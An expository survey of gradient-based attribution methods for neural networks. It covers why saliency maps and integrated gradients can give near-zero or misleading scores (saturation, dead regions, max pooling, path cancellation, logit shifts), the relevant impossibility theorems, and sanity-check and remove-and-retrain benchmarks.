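### The theorem of Srinivas and Fleuret

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that no saliency map can satisfy both completeness and weak dependence on the input. The theorem is about piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU networks, which equal a linear function plus a constant in each region.

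- Weak dependence means that the map is the same at every point of a region and depends only on the weights and constant of that region's formula.
- Completeness has a broader meaning here. The map and the input together must determine the output, but the scores don't have to add up to it. In the version with a baseline, the maps at both points must determine the change in the output.

Plain gradients satisfy weak dependence but not completeness. For example, max(0, 2x − 2) and max(0, 2x − 1) both have slope 0 at x = 0 and slope 2 at x = 2, but the first rises by 2 between these points and the second rises by 3.

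The general argument counts parameters.

1. With D inputs, the formula in a region has D weights and one constant, so D + 1 numbers describe it.
2. Under weak dependence, the map is a function of these D + 1 numbers. It contains only D scores.
3. Two different formulas must therefore produce the same map.
4. Two different linear formulas can't agree throughout a region, so at some point the outputs differ although the map and the input are the same. This contradicts completeness.

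The same argument works for a baseline in another region if we leave that region's formula unchanged. Step 3 also requires the map to vary continuously with the parameters, although the proof doesn't state this. Without continuity, a map could encode two numbers as one by interleaving their digits, but no practical method does this. Srinivas and Fleuret list two exceptions: ReLU networks without constants, and baselines in the same region as the example.

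Integrated gradients is complete, so it can't satisfy weak dependence. In an example from Srinivas and Fleuret, f is x1 + 3·x2 when both inputs are at most 1, and 3·x1 + x2 when both are above 1. With a baseline of zero, the input (1.5, 1.5) gets scores of 2.5 and 3.5, (2, 2) gets 4 and 4, and (4, 4) gets 10 and 6. At all three points the output is three times as sensitive to x1 as to x2. Srinivas and Fleuret call the first two results counter-intuitive, but both results correctly describe how the output changed between the baseline and the input. The gradient is the better choice for finding out what a small change to the current input would do.

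Their solution is to score the network's constants as well as its inputs. For a ReLU network with constants b_k, usually called biases,

f(x) = Σ_j x_j·(∂f/∂x_j) + Σ_k b_k·(∂f/∂b_k)

This holds because multiplying all the inputs and suitably scaled constants by the same factor multiplies the output by that factor. The input gradient and the bias terms together make up the full gradient, which satisfies both properties. For images, Srinivas and Fleuret combine these terms into a map called FullGrad. When they blackened the lowest-scoring pixels of ImageNet photographs, the output changed less using FullGrad's scores than using those of the other methods they tested. But FullGrad still gives each pixel a single score, so the theorem applies to it too.

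The full gradient doesn't help to decide whether a function uses a variable. For example, the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) uses x, since it rises until x = 1 and then stays at 1. But at x = 2, the full gradient attributes the whole output to the first constant and nothing to x. We also don't need the constants to decide which variables a function uses, because 2x + 1 and 2x + 5 both use x.

### Use on current models

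Language models represent each token, a word or piece of a word, as an embedding of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so each token has one partial derivative for each number. We can score a token by the norm of the vector of these derivatives, or by multiplying each derivative by the matching embedding value and adding up the products. Both methods require access to the model's weights, so most published tests use open-weight models.

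*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) extends plain saliency to whole tokens by using the length of the gradient, whose square is the sum of the squared partial derivatives. One of its scores explains the whole predicted distribution over next tokens instead of a single logit. This score starts from a measure of how far the distribution has moved. The measure is at its minimum of zero before any change, so its gradient there is always zero. However, its average over small random changes is proportional to a weighted sum of squared derivatives, and the score keeps only the term with the largest weight. The paper tests the approach on LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 models. The distribution score and a similar one for the model's confidence beat older gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and data set.

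Integrated gradients remains in wide use. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the Captum toolkit makes such methods easy to apply to transformers. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) uses integrated gradients to score parts of a model's written reasoning, usually with the embedding of a padding token as the baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that models never learn to treat a padding or zero embedding as missing information. It instead uses the mask embedding as the baseline in a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked text. Ordinary left-to-right models have no comparable embedding. Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, extend integrated gradients to the layers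 and successive steps of diffusion models while preserving completeness.

Researchers also apply these formulas to a model's internal components, such as attention heads. In attribution patching, which *MIB* (2025) uses as a baseline method in its benchmark, they run the model on two prompts, take the change in a component's activation, and multiply it by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. This is gradient times input with the second prompt as the baseline. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that this saves time because even GPT-2, a small model, has around 10,000 connections between components. Testing each one directly takes a separate run, but a few passes give the gradients for all of them. This paper and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also describe a version with integrated gradients for cases where the slope is close to zero at the original prompt. An attention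 head, unlike a position in a text, is the same component for every prompt, so averaging its squared slopes over many prompts gives a meaningful λ.

Newer methods often do better. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains a mask to rank a model's components by how much they contribute to its behaviour. On models up to Llama 3.1 8B, it significantly outperformed tuned versions of gradient times input and integrated gradients. It is still closely related to these older methods, because the gradient at its first training step is a form of gradient times input. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps completeness, so its scores add up to the change in the log-probability of the model's response. It multiplies the change in each token's embedding by a slope computed backward through the network.

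Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, tested integrated gradients on texts that join an irrelevant story to a passage containing the answer to a question. The score was the attribution on the passage's relevant words minus the attribution on the story. On GPT-J, LLaMA, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5 models, integrated gradients scored between −0.28 and −0.41, so it put more weight on the story. Their method, which adds second derivatives and the effect of masking each token, scored between 4.25 and 5.10. But the size of this advantage is hard to interpret, because their definition makes the attributions for each text add up to one and their method's attributions are never negative, so its score should not exceed 1.

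## Why can a variable that the model uses get a score near zero?

A variable that the model uses can get a score of zero, as an unused one does, if its slope is zero at the example or if its slopes cancel along the path from the baseline. The table shows four small functions. For λ, the inputs are independent and uniform over the range in brackets.

| Function | Example | Gradient | Integrated gradients (baseline) | λ (range) |
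|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − e^(−5x) | 1 | 0.034 | 0.993 (0) | 2.5 (0 to 1) |
| max(0, x1 + x2 − 2) | (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 (−1, −1) | 0.5, 0.5 (0 to 2) |
| max(x1, x2) | (1, 0.9) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 (0, 0) | 0.5, 0.5 (0 to 1) |
| x(1 − x) | 1 | −1 | 0 (0) | 0.333 (0 to 1) |

λ is well above zero in every row because it averages over points where the slope is not zero. With less varied data, it can miss some of these variables as well.

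### Saturation

A function saturates when it levels off. The function 1 − e^(−5x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.993 at x = 1, so x accounts for almost all of the output. But its slope, 5e^(−5x), falls from 5 at x = 0 to 0.034 at x = 1, which is the plain saliency score there. Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 includes the steep part and gives x a score of 0.993.

If the data are spread evenly from 0 to 1, λ is 2.5, which clearly shows that the function depends on x. If they are spread evenly from 1 to 2, λ is about 0.0001. This low score is a fair description of the data, since the output varies by less than 0.007 over them, but it would mislead someone who wants to know why the output is 0.99 and not 0.

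Sundararajan and colleagues looked for saturation in GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier. They took 30 random photographs and multiplied all the pixel values by a factor α, which they raised from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). The probability of the top class levelled off for every photograph, and for most by about α = 0.2, so it was barely changing with α by the time the image reached its original brightness.

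The softmax function partly explains the near-zero scores. With two classes, the slope of a probability with respect to the difference between the logits is p(1 − p), which is only 0.006 when p is 0.994. But the logits and the activations in the intermediate layers levelled off too, so differentiating the logit instead of the probability doesn't solve the problem.

The network labelled one photograph "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.994, but most of the pixels with large gradients were outside the camera. When Sundararajan and colleagues blackened parts of the image to the left of and above the camera, the probability rose to 0.997. They suggest that gradients for important features shrink late in training, once the network has learned those features and the example is far from the decision boundary. However, very dark photographs are unusual inputs, so this experiment measures saturation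 along one artificial path and not among natural photographs.

### Dead regions

A ReLU unit has zero slope wherever its input is negative. Pramanik and colleagues give the example max(0, x1 + x2 − 2). At the origin, the unit's input is −2, so the output and its slopes with respect to x1 and x2 are all 0. But raising x1 to 2.1 raises the output to 0.1.

Integrated gradients also gives both variables a score of 0 if the baseline is (−1, −1), because the unit's input only rises from −4 to −2 along the path. SmoothGrad gives them scores near zero, because with a noise level of σ = 0.4, only about one noisy copy in 5,000 activates the unit.

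If the data fill the square between −1 and 1, λ is zero for both variables, which is correct because x1 + x2 never exceeds 2 there. If they fill the square between 0 and 2, the unit is active for half the points and each λ is ½.

Smooth activation functions have the same problem in a milder form. The slope of softplus, log(1 + e^z), is 0.12 at z = −2 and 0.00005 at z = −10. The score is no longer exactly zero, but it may be too small to notice.

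### Do second derivatives help?

Pramanik and colleagues propose adding second derivatives to the score. Near a point x, a smooth function satisfies

f(x + h) ≈ f(x) + f′(x)·h + ½·f″(x)·h²

so when the slope is zero, the second derivative determines how the output changes for small h. This works for x² at x = 0, where the slope is 0 and the second derivative is 2.

Second derivatives reveal a variable at a maximum or minimum, but not where the function is flat. In a dead region, such as around the origin for max(0, x1 + x2 − 2), every second derivative is zero, just like the slopes. Second derivatives help little more under saturation. For 1 − e^(−5x), the second derivative is always five times as large as the slope, with the opposite sign, so the two shrink at the same rate.

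The method that Pramanik and colleagues built, HETA, also uses two other quantities. It scores how much token i contributes to a language model's prediction of the next token:

score_i = M_i·(½·S_i + ½·D_i)

- M_i is the share of the attention flowing into the prediction that comes from token i, weighted by the size of the information it carries.
- S_i is the size of the second derivatives of the predicted token's log-probability with respect to token i's embedding.
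- D_i is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the predicted distribution changes when they mask token i.

D_i doesn't use derivatives, so it can detect a token in a flat region as long as masking the token moves the input out of that region.

Another test is more informative about the role of second derivatives than the earlier one with irrelevant stories. Pramanik and colleagues copied internal activations from a text containing the evidence for an answer into a text without that evidence, then checked whether any of a method's top five tokens came from the evidence. The table gives averages over four language models.

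| Method | Evidence among the top five |
|---|---|
| HETA | 86% |
| HETA without second derivatives | 77% |
| HETA without masking | 73% |
| HETA without attention | 70% |
| Integrated gradients | 52% |

Removing the second derivatives hurt performance the least, and the method still beat integrated gradients by 25 percentage points without them. In another experiment, Pramanik and colleagues replaced the second derivatives with squared gradients, which are the single-example counterpart of λ. This cut the running time for 1,000 texts from 455 to 240 seconds. It also lowered agreement with the tokens that two other language models had marked as evidence, from an F1 score of 0.89 to 0.81.

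One test measures how strongly the model's output responds when the input is perturbed according to the scores. On GPT-J, second derivatives alone reached 2.89, attention alone 3.12, and the full method 9.78. The last figure is supposed to be an average over data sets, but the three GPT-J results reported separately average only 7.8. The evidence favours the combination, and second derivatives seem to help a little, but it doesn't show that they solve vanishing gradients.

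### Max pooling

The function max(x1, x2) returns the larger of its two inputs. At (1, 0.9) its gradient is (1, 0), so x2 scores zero. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives the same scores, because x1 is the larger input all along the path. But if x1 dropped to 0, the output would fall only to 0.9, the value of x2.

Many networks contain max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of several activations. Suppose such a network detects a pattern anywhere in its input, and the input contains two copies of that pattern. The copy with the larger activation gets the whole gradient, and the other gets none. If the activations are equal, the software may still send the whole gradient to one copy.

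The zero for x2 correctly shows that small changes to x2 don't affect the output, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model can't use x2. Averaging over inputs gives both variables nonzero scores if each is sometimes the larger one, which is why both λ values in the table are ½.

### Networks whose computation is known

When a trained network's explanation looks wrong, we usually can't tell whether the attribution method has failed or the network has learned something unexpected. *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński et al., 2026) avoids this ambiguity by setting the weights of 14 networks by hand. Each network takes a molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and detects one chemical motif, such as an aldehyde group. The networks made no errors on millions of real molecules, so we know which atoms should get high scores.

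Matuszek and colleagues built each network with two alternative final steps. The first uses max pooling, which takes the largest activation p over all the atoms. The second caps the output at 1. If only one atom is active, the second step computes min(p, 1), which rises until p = 1 and is then flat.

The table shows how well each method ranks atoms in the motif above the others, measured by the area under the ROC curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5. Each score is an average over the 14 networks, on molecules that contain the motif.

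| Method | Max pooling | Output limited to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain saliency | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley values, by sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |

With the limited output, plain saliency and gradient times input score exactly 0.5 for all 14 networks. A molecule with the motif always has p of at least 1, where the output is flat, so both methods give every atom a score of zero. Integrated gradients starts from an all-zero input and passes through the range where the output rises, so it ranks the atoms almost perfectly.

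With max pooling, all three gradient methods miss extra copies of the motif, and integrating along the path doesn't recover them. Suppose a molecule has two separate copies of equal size, and only one gets positive scores. The atoms in that copy rank above all the atoms outside the motif, while the atoms in the other copy tie with those outside, so the molecule's score is 0.75. For one motif, the average over molecules was 0.870 for all three methods.

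Integrated gradients also made mistakes with the limited output. For one motif, it ranked the atoms perfectly in only 964 of 1,137 molecules. Part of that network checks whether a nitrogen atom has at least four carbon neighbours. When the path has scaled all the features by α, this check returns max(0, 4α³ − 3), which is zero until α is about 0.91 and then rises to 1. While it rises, a carbon outside the motif can increase the output, so integrated gradients attributes part of the output to that carbon.

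Matuszek and colleagues then deliberately made this problem worse by building a second aldehyde detector with six layers instead of one. The new network makes the same predictions for real molecules but responds differently to the scaled-down inputs on the path. Integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule they tested with the original network, but in only 7.6% with the new one.

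Another example is a more conventional graph network whose weights were set by hand to detect molecules that contain both fluorine and a carbon–oxygen double bond. Integrated gradients scored only 0.708 on average, and plain saliency scored 0.788. The network represents both oxygen atoms and masked atoms as lists of zeros, so going from the baseline to the example changes nothing for the oxygen. Integrated gradients therefore gives the oxygen no credit, although replacing it with another element would break the motif.

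These results prove that the failures can occur, and because the weights are known, we can see why. As Matuszek and colleagues stress, the results don't show how common the failures are in trained networks. An output that becomes completely flat as soon as the network detects a motif is an extreme case of saturation.

### Cancellation along the path

The function x(1 − x) is 0 at x = 0, rises to ¼ at x = ½, and returns to 0 at x = 1. Its slope, 1 − 2x, falls from 1 to −1. With a baseline of 0 and an example at 1, the positive and negative slopes cancel, so integrated gradients gives x a score of 0. Averaging the squared slopes instead gives 1/3.

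The output is the same at x = 0 and x = 1, so any complete method must give x a score of zero when it is the only variable. The model still uses x, and even small changes to x around 1 affect the output, since the slope there is −1.

Using many baselines changes which inputs get a score of zero, but some still do. If the baselines are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average output is 1/6. The output at x = 0.789 is also 1/6, so the score there is zero, even though the slope is −0.577.

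### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this kind of failure is possible at any example. They cite researchers who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that some eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit. Under the theorem, the scores alone are not enough to support that conclusion.

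Inferring a feature's effect from attribution scores can be treated as a hypothesis test. A user wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves by up to δ from its value in the example and the other features stay fixed. The null hypothesis is that the output follows one curve, such as a flat line, and the alternative is that it follows another, such as a rising line. The user sees only the attribution scores for the example and decides whether to reject the null hypothesis, possibly using a coin toss as well.

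Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Each is calculated for the model on which the test does worst, among those that fit the relevant hypothesis. A user who ignores the scores and rejects the null hypothesis 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, which add up to 1. According to the theorem, no test based on scores from a complete and linear attribution method can make this sum greater than 1.

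"Linear" here means that when the model is a sum of one-variable functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used version of Shapley values, are both complete and linear. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

- The feature is continuous and can move beyond the neighbourhood of the example, and the baseline has some probability of lying outside that neighbourhood.
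- The possible models include functions that follow either curve inside the neighbourhood and consist of straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions when the curves are also made of straight pieces.

We can build a counterexample with one feature. Let the example be x = 1, the baseline 0, and the neighbourhood the interval from 0.8 to 1.2. Consider three models:

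- The rising model is −0.25x up to x = 0.8, and x − 1 from there on.
- The falling model is 0.25x up to x = 0.8, and 1 − x from there on.
- The flat model is 0 everywhere.

All three functions are continuous and return 0 at both the baseline and the example, so a complete method must give x a score of 0 in each. The user sees the same score each time and must make the same decision. If the user rejects with probability r, specificity is at most 1 − r and sensitivity is at most r, so their sum is at most 1.

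The proof works the same way for any two curves. Inside the neighbourhood, the model follows the chosen curve. Outside it, the slope of a straight piece can be adjusted to produce any score. For example, a model that rises from −1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 0.8 and then stays flat gives x a score of 1, although small changes to x around the example have no effect. In a model with more features, linearity ensures that adding separate functions of the other features doesn't change the score for x.

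Complete and linear methods do exist, but the theorem shows that their scores don't determine how the model behaves near the example. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly describe the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

### Is the failure common?

A worst-case theorem does not show whether the scores are informative for most models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider random models of the form a·xⁿ − x, where a has a standard normal distribution. They conclude that if the average of xⁿ over the baseline is between ½ and 1, the score at x = 1 has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

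Suppose n = 2 and the baseline has mean 0 and variance 0.75. The slope at x = 1 is positive if a is above 0.5, but the score is positive only if a is above 4, so the signs disagree 31% of the time. The proof needs the baseline to have mean zero, which the proposition doesn't state. A single baseline at x = 0.775 meets the stated condition, since the average of x² is 0.6, but the signs then disagree only about 2% of the time.

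The experiments used networks trained on eight data sets, five of them tables and three of them image collections. The average test accuracies on four of the tables were 100% for the origin of wines, 80% for credit approval, 99% for chess endings and 85% for protein locations in bacteria. The fifth table was on the age of abalone, where the output is a number, and the mean squared error was 4.5. On the images, the average test accuracies were 99% for MNIST, 90% for Fashion-MNIST and 80% for CIFAR-10.

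For each data set, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and computed scores for 20 test examples. To find out how a network really behaved, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and ran the network on 20 such variations. They set two tasks:

1. Predict from the signed score whether raising the feature increases the output more than lowering it does.
2. Predict from the size of the score whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature, meaning that its variance is above the 80th percentile of the variances they measured on 100 other examples.

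ROC curves drawn by repeating each test with 40 cutoffs showed that SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. On the tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a linear model to the outputs around an example) sometimes did much better. On the image data, all the methods were close to random guessing.

Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tables are often simple enough for a local slope to describe them well. The image results are also harder to interpret because each feature was a single pixel. Changing one pixel hardly affects the output, and with the smallest changes they tried, rounding hid the effect completely. The poor results may therefore be weak evidence about larger parts of an image, which people usually want to know about.

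### What can answer the question instead?

Attribution scores can still be useful. The theorem assumes that the user knows little about the model and asks about small changes near the example, whereas a complete score describes the difference from a baseline that may be far away. If the user knows that the model is linear, the scores from integrated gradients and SHAP describe it correctly. But knowing a limit on the model's steepness isn't enough, because the counterexamples don't need steep slopes.

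The plain gradient is not complete, and it distinguishes the rising, falling and flat models, whose slopes are 1, −1 and 0. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can reliably separate features with some effect from those with much less, if the changes stay within a small enough distance. They choose this distance separately for each model. For example, the gradient of max(0, x − 0.001) at x = 0 is zero, which correctly predicts the effect of increases in x up to 0.001 but not larger ones. A single distance works for a whole class of models only if there is a limit on how quickly their slopes change. If the slope changes by at most M per unit, the gradient's prediction for a change of size h is wrong by at most M·h²/2.

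The average squared slope over the neighbourhood covers a range of changes to x. It is 1 for the rising and falling models and 0 for the flat one, so it shows whether a model depends on x near the example, but not in which direction.

The most direct way to check whether a model uses a feature is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose the slope never exceeds 1, and we want to know whether raising a feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01 or more. If it can, the output must differ from its original value across a range of feature values at least 0.01 wide, so five tests spaced 0.01 apart are certain to find a difference. The number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, require about 20,000 random tests to detect an effect of this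 size more than 90% of the time.

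## Why can a gradient score be large for a variable that does not matter?

If a partial derivative isn't zero, changing that input alone changes the function's output, but the change may not matter. It can be tiny, as with 0.01·sin(1000x), whose slope reaches 10 although its output stays within 0.01 of zero. It may happen only at combinations of inputs that never occur, or it may affect a classifier's logits without affecting its probabilities. Some saliency methods also alter the gradient so much that their maps reflect the image more than the model.

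### Directions the data never take

Suppose a model forecasts a series from its last two values, x1 and x2, and x2 = δ·x1 in all the data. Compare two models:

- The first is β·x2.
- The second is β·x2 + γ·(x2 − δ·x1).

The expression in brackets is zero for all the data, so both models make the same predictions there. But their partial derivatives with respect to x1 are 0 and −γδ. If β = 1 and γ = δ = ½, both models return 1 at the data point (2, 1), where their slopes in x1 are 0 and −0.25. Increasing γ can make the second slope as steep as we like without changing any prediction on the data.

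Ordinary training doesn't push γ to zero. When gradient descent fits a linear model, each example changes the two weights in proportion to its two inputs, so every update is a multiple of (1, δ). The part of the weights perpendicular to (1, δ) keeps its random starting value. Penalizing squared weights removes that part, but the fitted model is then 0.4·x1 + 0.2·x2, which has a steeper slope in x1 than in x2.

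*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) tests attribution methods on this pair of models. It also includes a third model, β·x2 + γ·x1, on data where x2 equals δ·x1 plus noise, so that x1 has an effect of its own. The table shows the average score of x1.

| Method | β·x2 | β·x2 + γ·x1 | β·x2 + γ·(x2 − δ·x1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain saliency | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
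| SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| FIT and WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The study counts every nonzero score in the last column as a failure because it requires two models that agree on the support of the data to get the same scores. Gradients can't meet this requirement because a partial derivative measures how the output changes with a step off the line x2 = δ·x1.

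The gradient is correct if we care about interventions. Suppose an engineer choosing between the two models wants to know how each responds when a faulty sensor reports x1 as 3 instead of 2, while x2 stays at 1. The first model still forecasts 1, but the second forecasts 0.75 because its slope in x1 is −0.25.

The study is inconsistent about which reading it uses. For real data, it proposes checking an explanation by changing an input while holding the rest fixed. If the explanation shows no direct influence from that input, the forecast should stay the same. In the model with γ, changing x1 does change the forecast, so the score of zero that the study treats as correct would fail this check.

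The study also requires an input to score zero if it adds no information about the output once the other inputs are known. Here each input can be worked out from the other, as with exact copies of a variable, so both would have to score zero even though together they determine the forecast.

FIT and WinIT replace an input with a value drawn from its distribution given the other inputs, which keeps the altered data realistic. They correctly ignore behaviour off the line, but in this test they also missed the real effect of x1 in the middle column.

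Another option is to measure the slope along the line. Raising x1 by 1 and x2 by δ changes the output of both models by βδ. This slope is the same for any two smooth models that agree on the data, but because both inputs change together, it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from each.

Shapley values involve the same choice. Sarpong and Commey note that the version that breaks the dependence between inputs and the version that preserves it give the same values only when the inputs are independent.

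### Adding the same function to every logit

A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits. With two classes, A and B, the softmax function gives

p_A = 1/(1 + e^(−(z_A − z_B)))

where z_A and z_B are the logits. Suppose z_A = x1 and z_B = 0. At the point (1, 2), the probability of A is 0.731. Now add 100·x2 to both logits, which become 201 and 200. The difference is still 1, so the probability is still 0.731. But the slope of z_A in x2 has risen from 0 to 100, and λ_2 for this logit has risen from 0 to 10,000.

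Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, whatever the function and the number of classes, so a logit's gradient can take any form. They note that many saliency methods, including their own FullGrad, differentiate a single logit.

The derivative is correct here, since the logit does depend on x2. The mistake is to treat it as a fact about the classification. To avoid this, we can differentiate an output that doesn't change when we add the same function to every logit. One such output is the log of a class's probability:

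slope of log p_i = slope of z_i − Σ_j p_j·(slope of z_j)

The probabilities add up to 1, so the slope of any function added to every logit cancels. It also cancels in the gradient of the probability itself and in the gradient of the difference between two logits.

When the model is confident, probabilities and their logs saturate, so their gradients become small, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise from training can dominate them. The difference between two logits doesn't saturate like this, but it requires choosing a second class to compare against. The log-odds, log(p_i/(1 − p_i)), avoid both problems by comparing a class with all the others combined.

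If logit gradients can take any form, it is puzzling that they often highlight sensible parts of an image. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a class's logit also reflects how typical an image is of that class, even though training doesn't ask for this. They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with four versions of an 18-layer network:

- an ordinary network
- one with a score-matching penalty, which makes the logits behave more like the log of the density of real images
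- one with a penalty that has the opposite effect
- one with a penalty on the length of the logit's gradient

For each network, they changed random images to raise the logit of a chosen class. They then tested whether a separately trained classifier could recognize that class in the changed images.

| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated images recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
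| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Opposite of score matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Gradient-length penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The third network classifies photographs only slightly worse than the ordinary one, but its logits contain much less information about what the classes look like.

Srinivas and Fleuret then used each network's gradients to find the least relevant pixels, replaced those pixels with the image's mean value, and measured accuracy. Gradients from the score-matching and gradient-length networks were best at finding pixels that the ordinary network did not need, better even than the ordinary network's own gradients. A map can therefore do well on this test because it reflects what images look like, even if it comes from a different network than the one it is supposed to explain.

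These experiments support the suggestion but don't prove it, because the penalties also changed the networks' accuracy. The algebra doesn't depend on the experiments. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret a classifier.

### Randomizing the model or the labels

If a map shows what a model learned, it should change when we destroy what the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways:

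- They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down to the input, and recomputed the map at each stage.
- They shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomized the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 stages. It also used smaller networks trained on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and shuffled labels only for these smaller networks.

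Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, as did the maps from GradCAM, which combines a late layer's activations using their average gradients. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, gave almost the same map however many layers were random, so its map can't show what the network has learned.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients still produced maps of a bird that looked like the bird when several layers of the network had random weights. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar, but the correlation between the signed scores before and after randomization fell to zero almost immediately.

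The maps look alike because each slope is multiplied by the pixel's value. Suppose an image has three pixels with values 0, 0 and 1. If the trained network's slopes are 3, −2 and 5, the scores are 0, 0 and 5. If a network with random weights has slopes of −1, 4 and −2, the scores are 0, 0 and −2. Both maps highlight only the third pixel because it is the only one that isn't black.

Even the true gradients of an untrained convolutional network can trace the outlines in an image. The network applies the same small filters at every position, so in a uniform area the same ReLU units are active around every pixel and the gradients are the same. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, and the gradients change with it. Adebayo and colleagues show that an edge detector, which involves no model, produces pictures very similar to some saliency maps.

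The results also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. On these images, guided backpropagation passes the tests as well as plain gradients do, because its map highlights the right object for the trained network but not for the random one. An image of a single digit on a black background has little else for a map to highlight, which may explain some of the earlier failures.

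A map that is supposed to show what a model learned must pass these tests, but passing them isn't enough. A program could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and colour the pixels with the results. Its map would pass both tests because it would change completely with the weights, but it would be useless. Guided backpropagation can also pass on some images, even though it can give an unused variable a nonzero score.

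### Shifting the inputs

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units to recognize handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. Its input pixel values ranged from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel value and adjusted the constants in the first layer to compensate, so every prediction stayed the same.

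For a single pixel and the function 2x, the shifted version is 2x + 2. The slope is 2 in both cases, so plain saliency and λ don't change. But gradient times input does:

| Pixel | Score before the shift | Score after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0·2 = 0 | −1·2 = −2 |
| White | 1·2 = 2 | 0·2 = 0 |

The shift moves the only nonzero score from the white pixel to the black one, although the two models give the same output for every image.

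Integrated gradients also failed with a baseline of zero, which is black in the first encoding and white in the second. It passed when Kindermans and colleagues set the baseline to the lowest pixel value in the data. But when they shifted the inputs by a picture of checkered boxes instead of a constant, black no longer had the same value at every pixel, and integrated gradients failed with both baselines.

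Integrated gradients gives the same scores if we convert the baseline along with the data, so the formula isn't the problem. The test shows that a baseline chosen by convention can mean something different after the encoding changes.

Passing this test is weak evidence that a method is good. Guided backpropagation passes it because shifting the inputs and constants together leaves the weights and activations unchanged.

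### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether the pixels with the highest scores contain information about the label. Their method is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network and compute a score for every pixel of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, starting with the highest scores, with the average colour.
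3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A larger fall in accuracy indicates better scores. Retraining is necessary because a network can fail on altered images only because it was not trained on similar ones. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. After retraining on such images, it was 63.53%.

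Another test used artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, and the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative inputs first. Without retraining, removing the uninformative inputs quickly reduced accuracy, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 were gone and informative inputs were being removed.

The main experiment tested 18 scoring methods on three large collections of photographs, using 540 altered data sets. Removing the pixels that scored highest under the best-known methods (plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients) reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels, whatever share was removed from 10% to 90%. SmoothGrad was no better, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad were far better than random.

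SmoothGrad-Squared is the average squared derivative around one example. Its gain supports squaring slopes before averaging them, though part of the gain may come simply from removing their signs. Squaring a single gradient map, with no averaging, moved it from worse than random to slightly better than random. Squaring doesn't change a ranking by absolute value, so the original rankings probably used signed slopes. A signed ranking puts the most negative slopes at the bottom, even though the output is very sensitive to those pixels.

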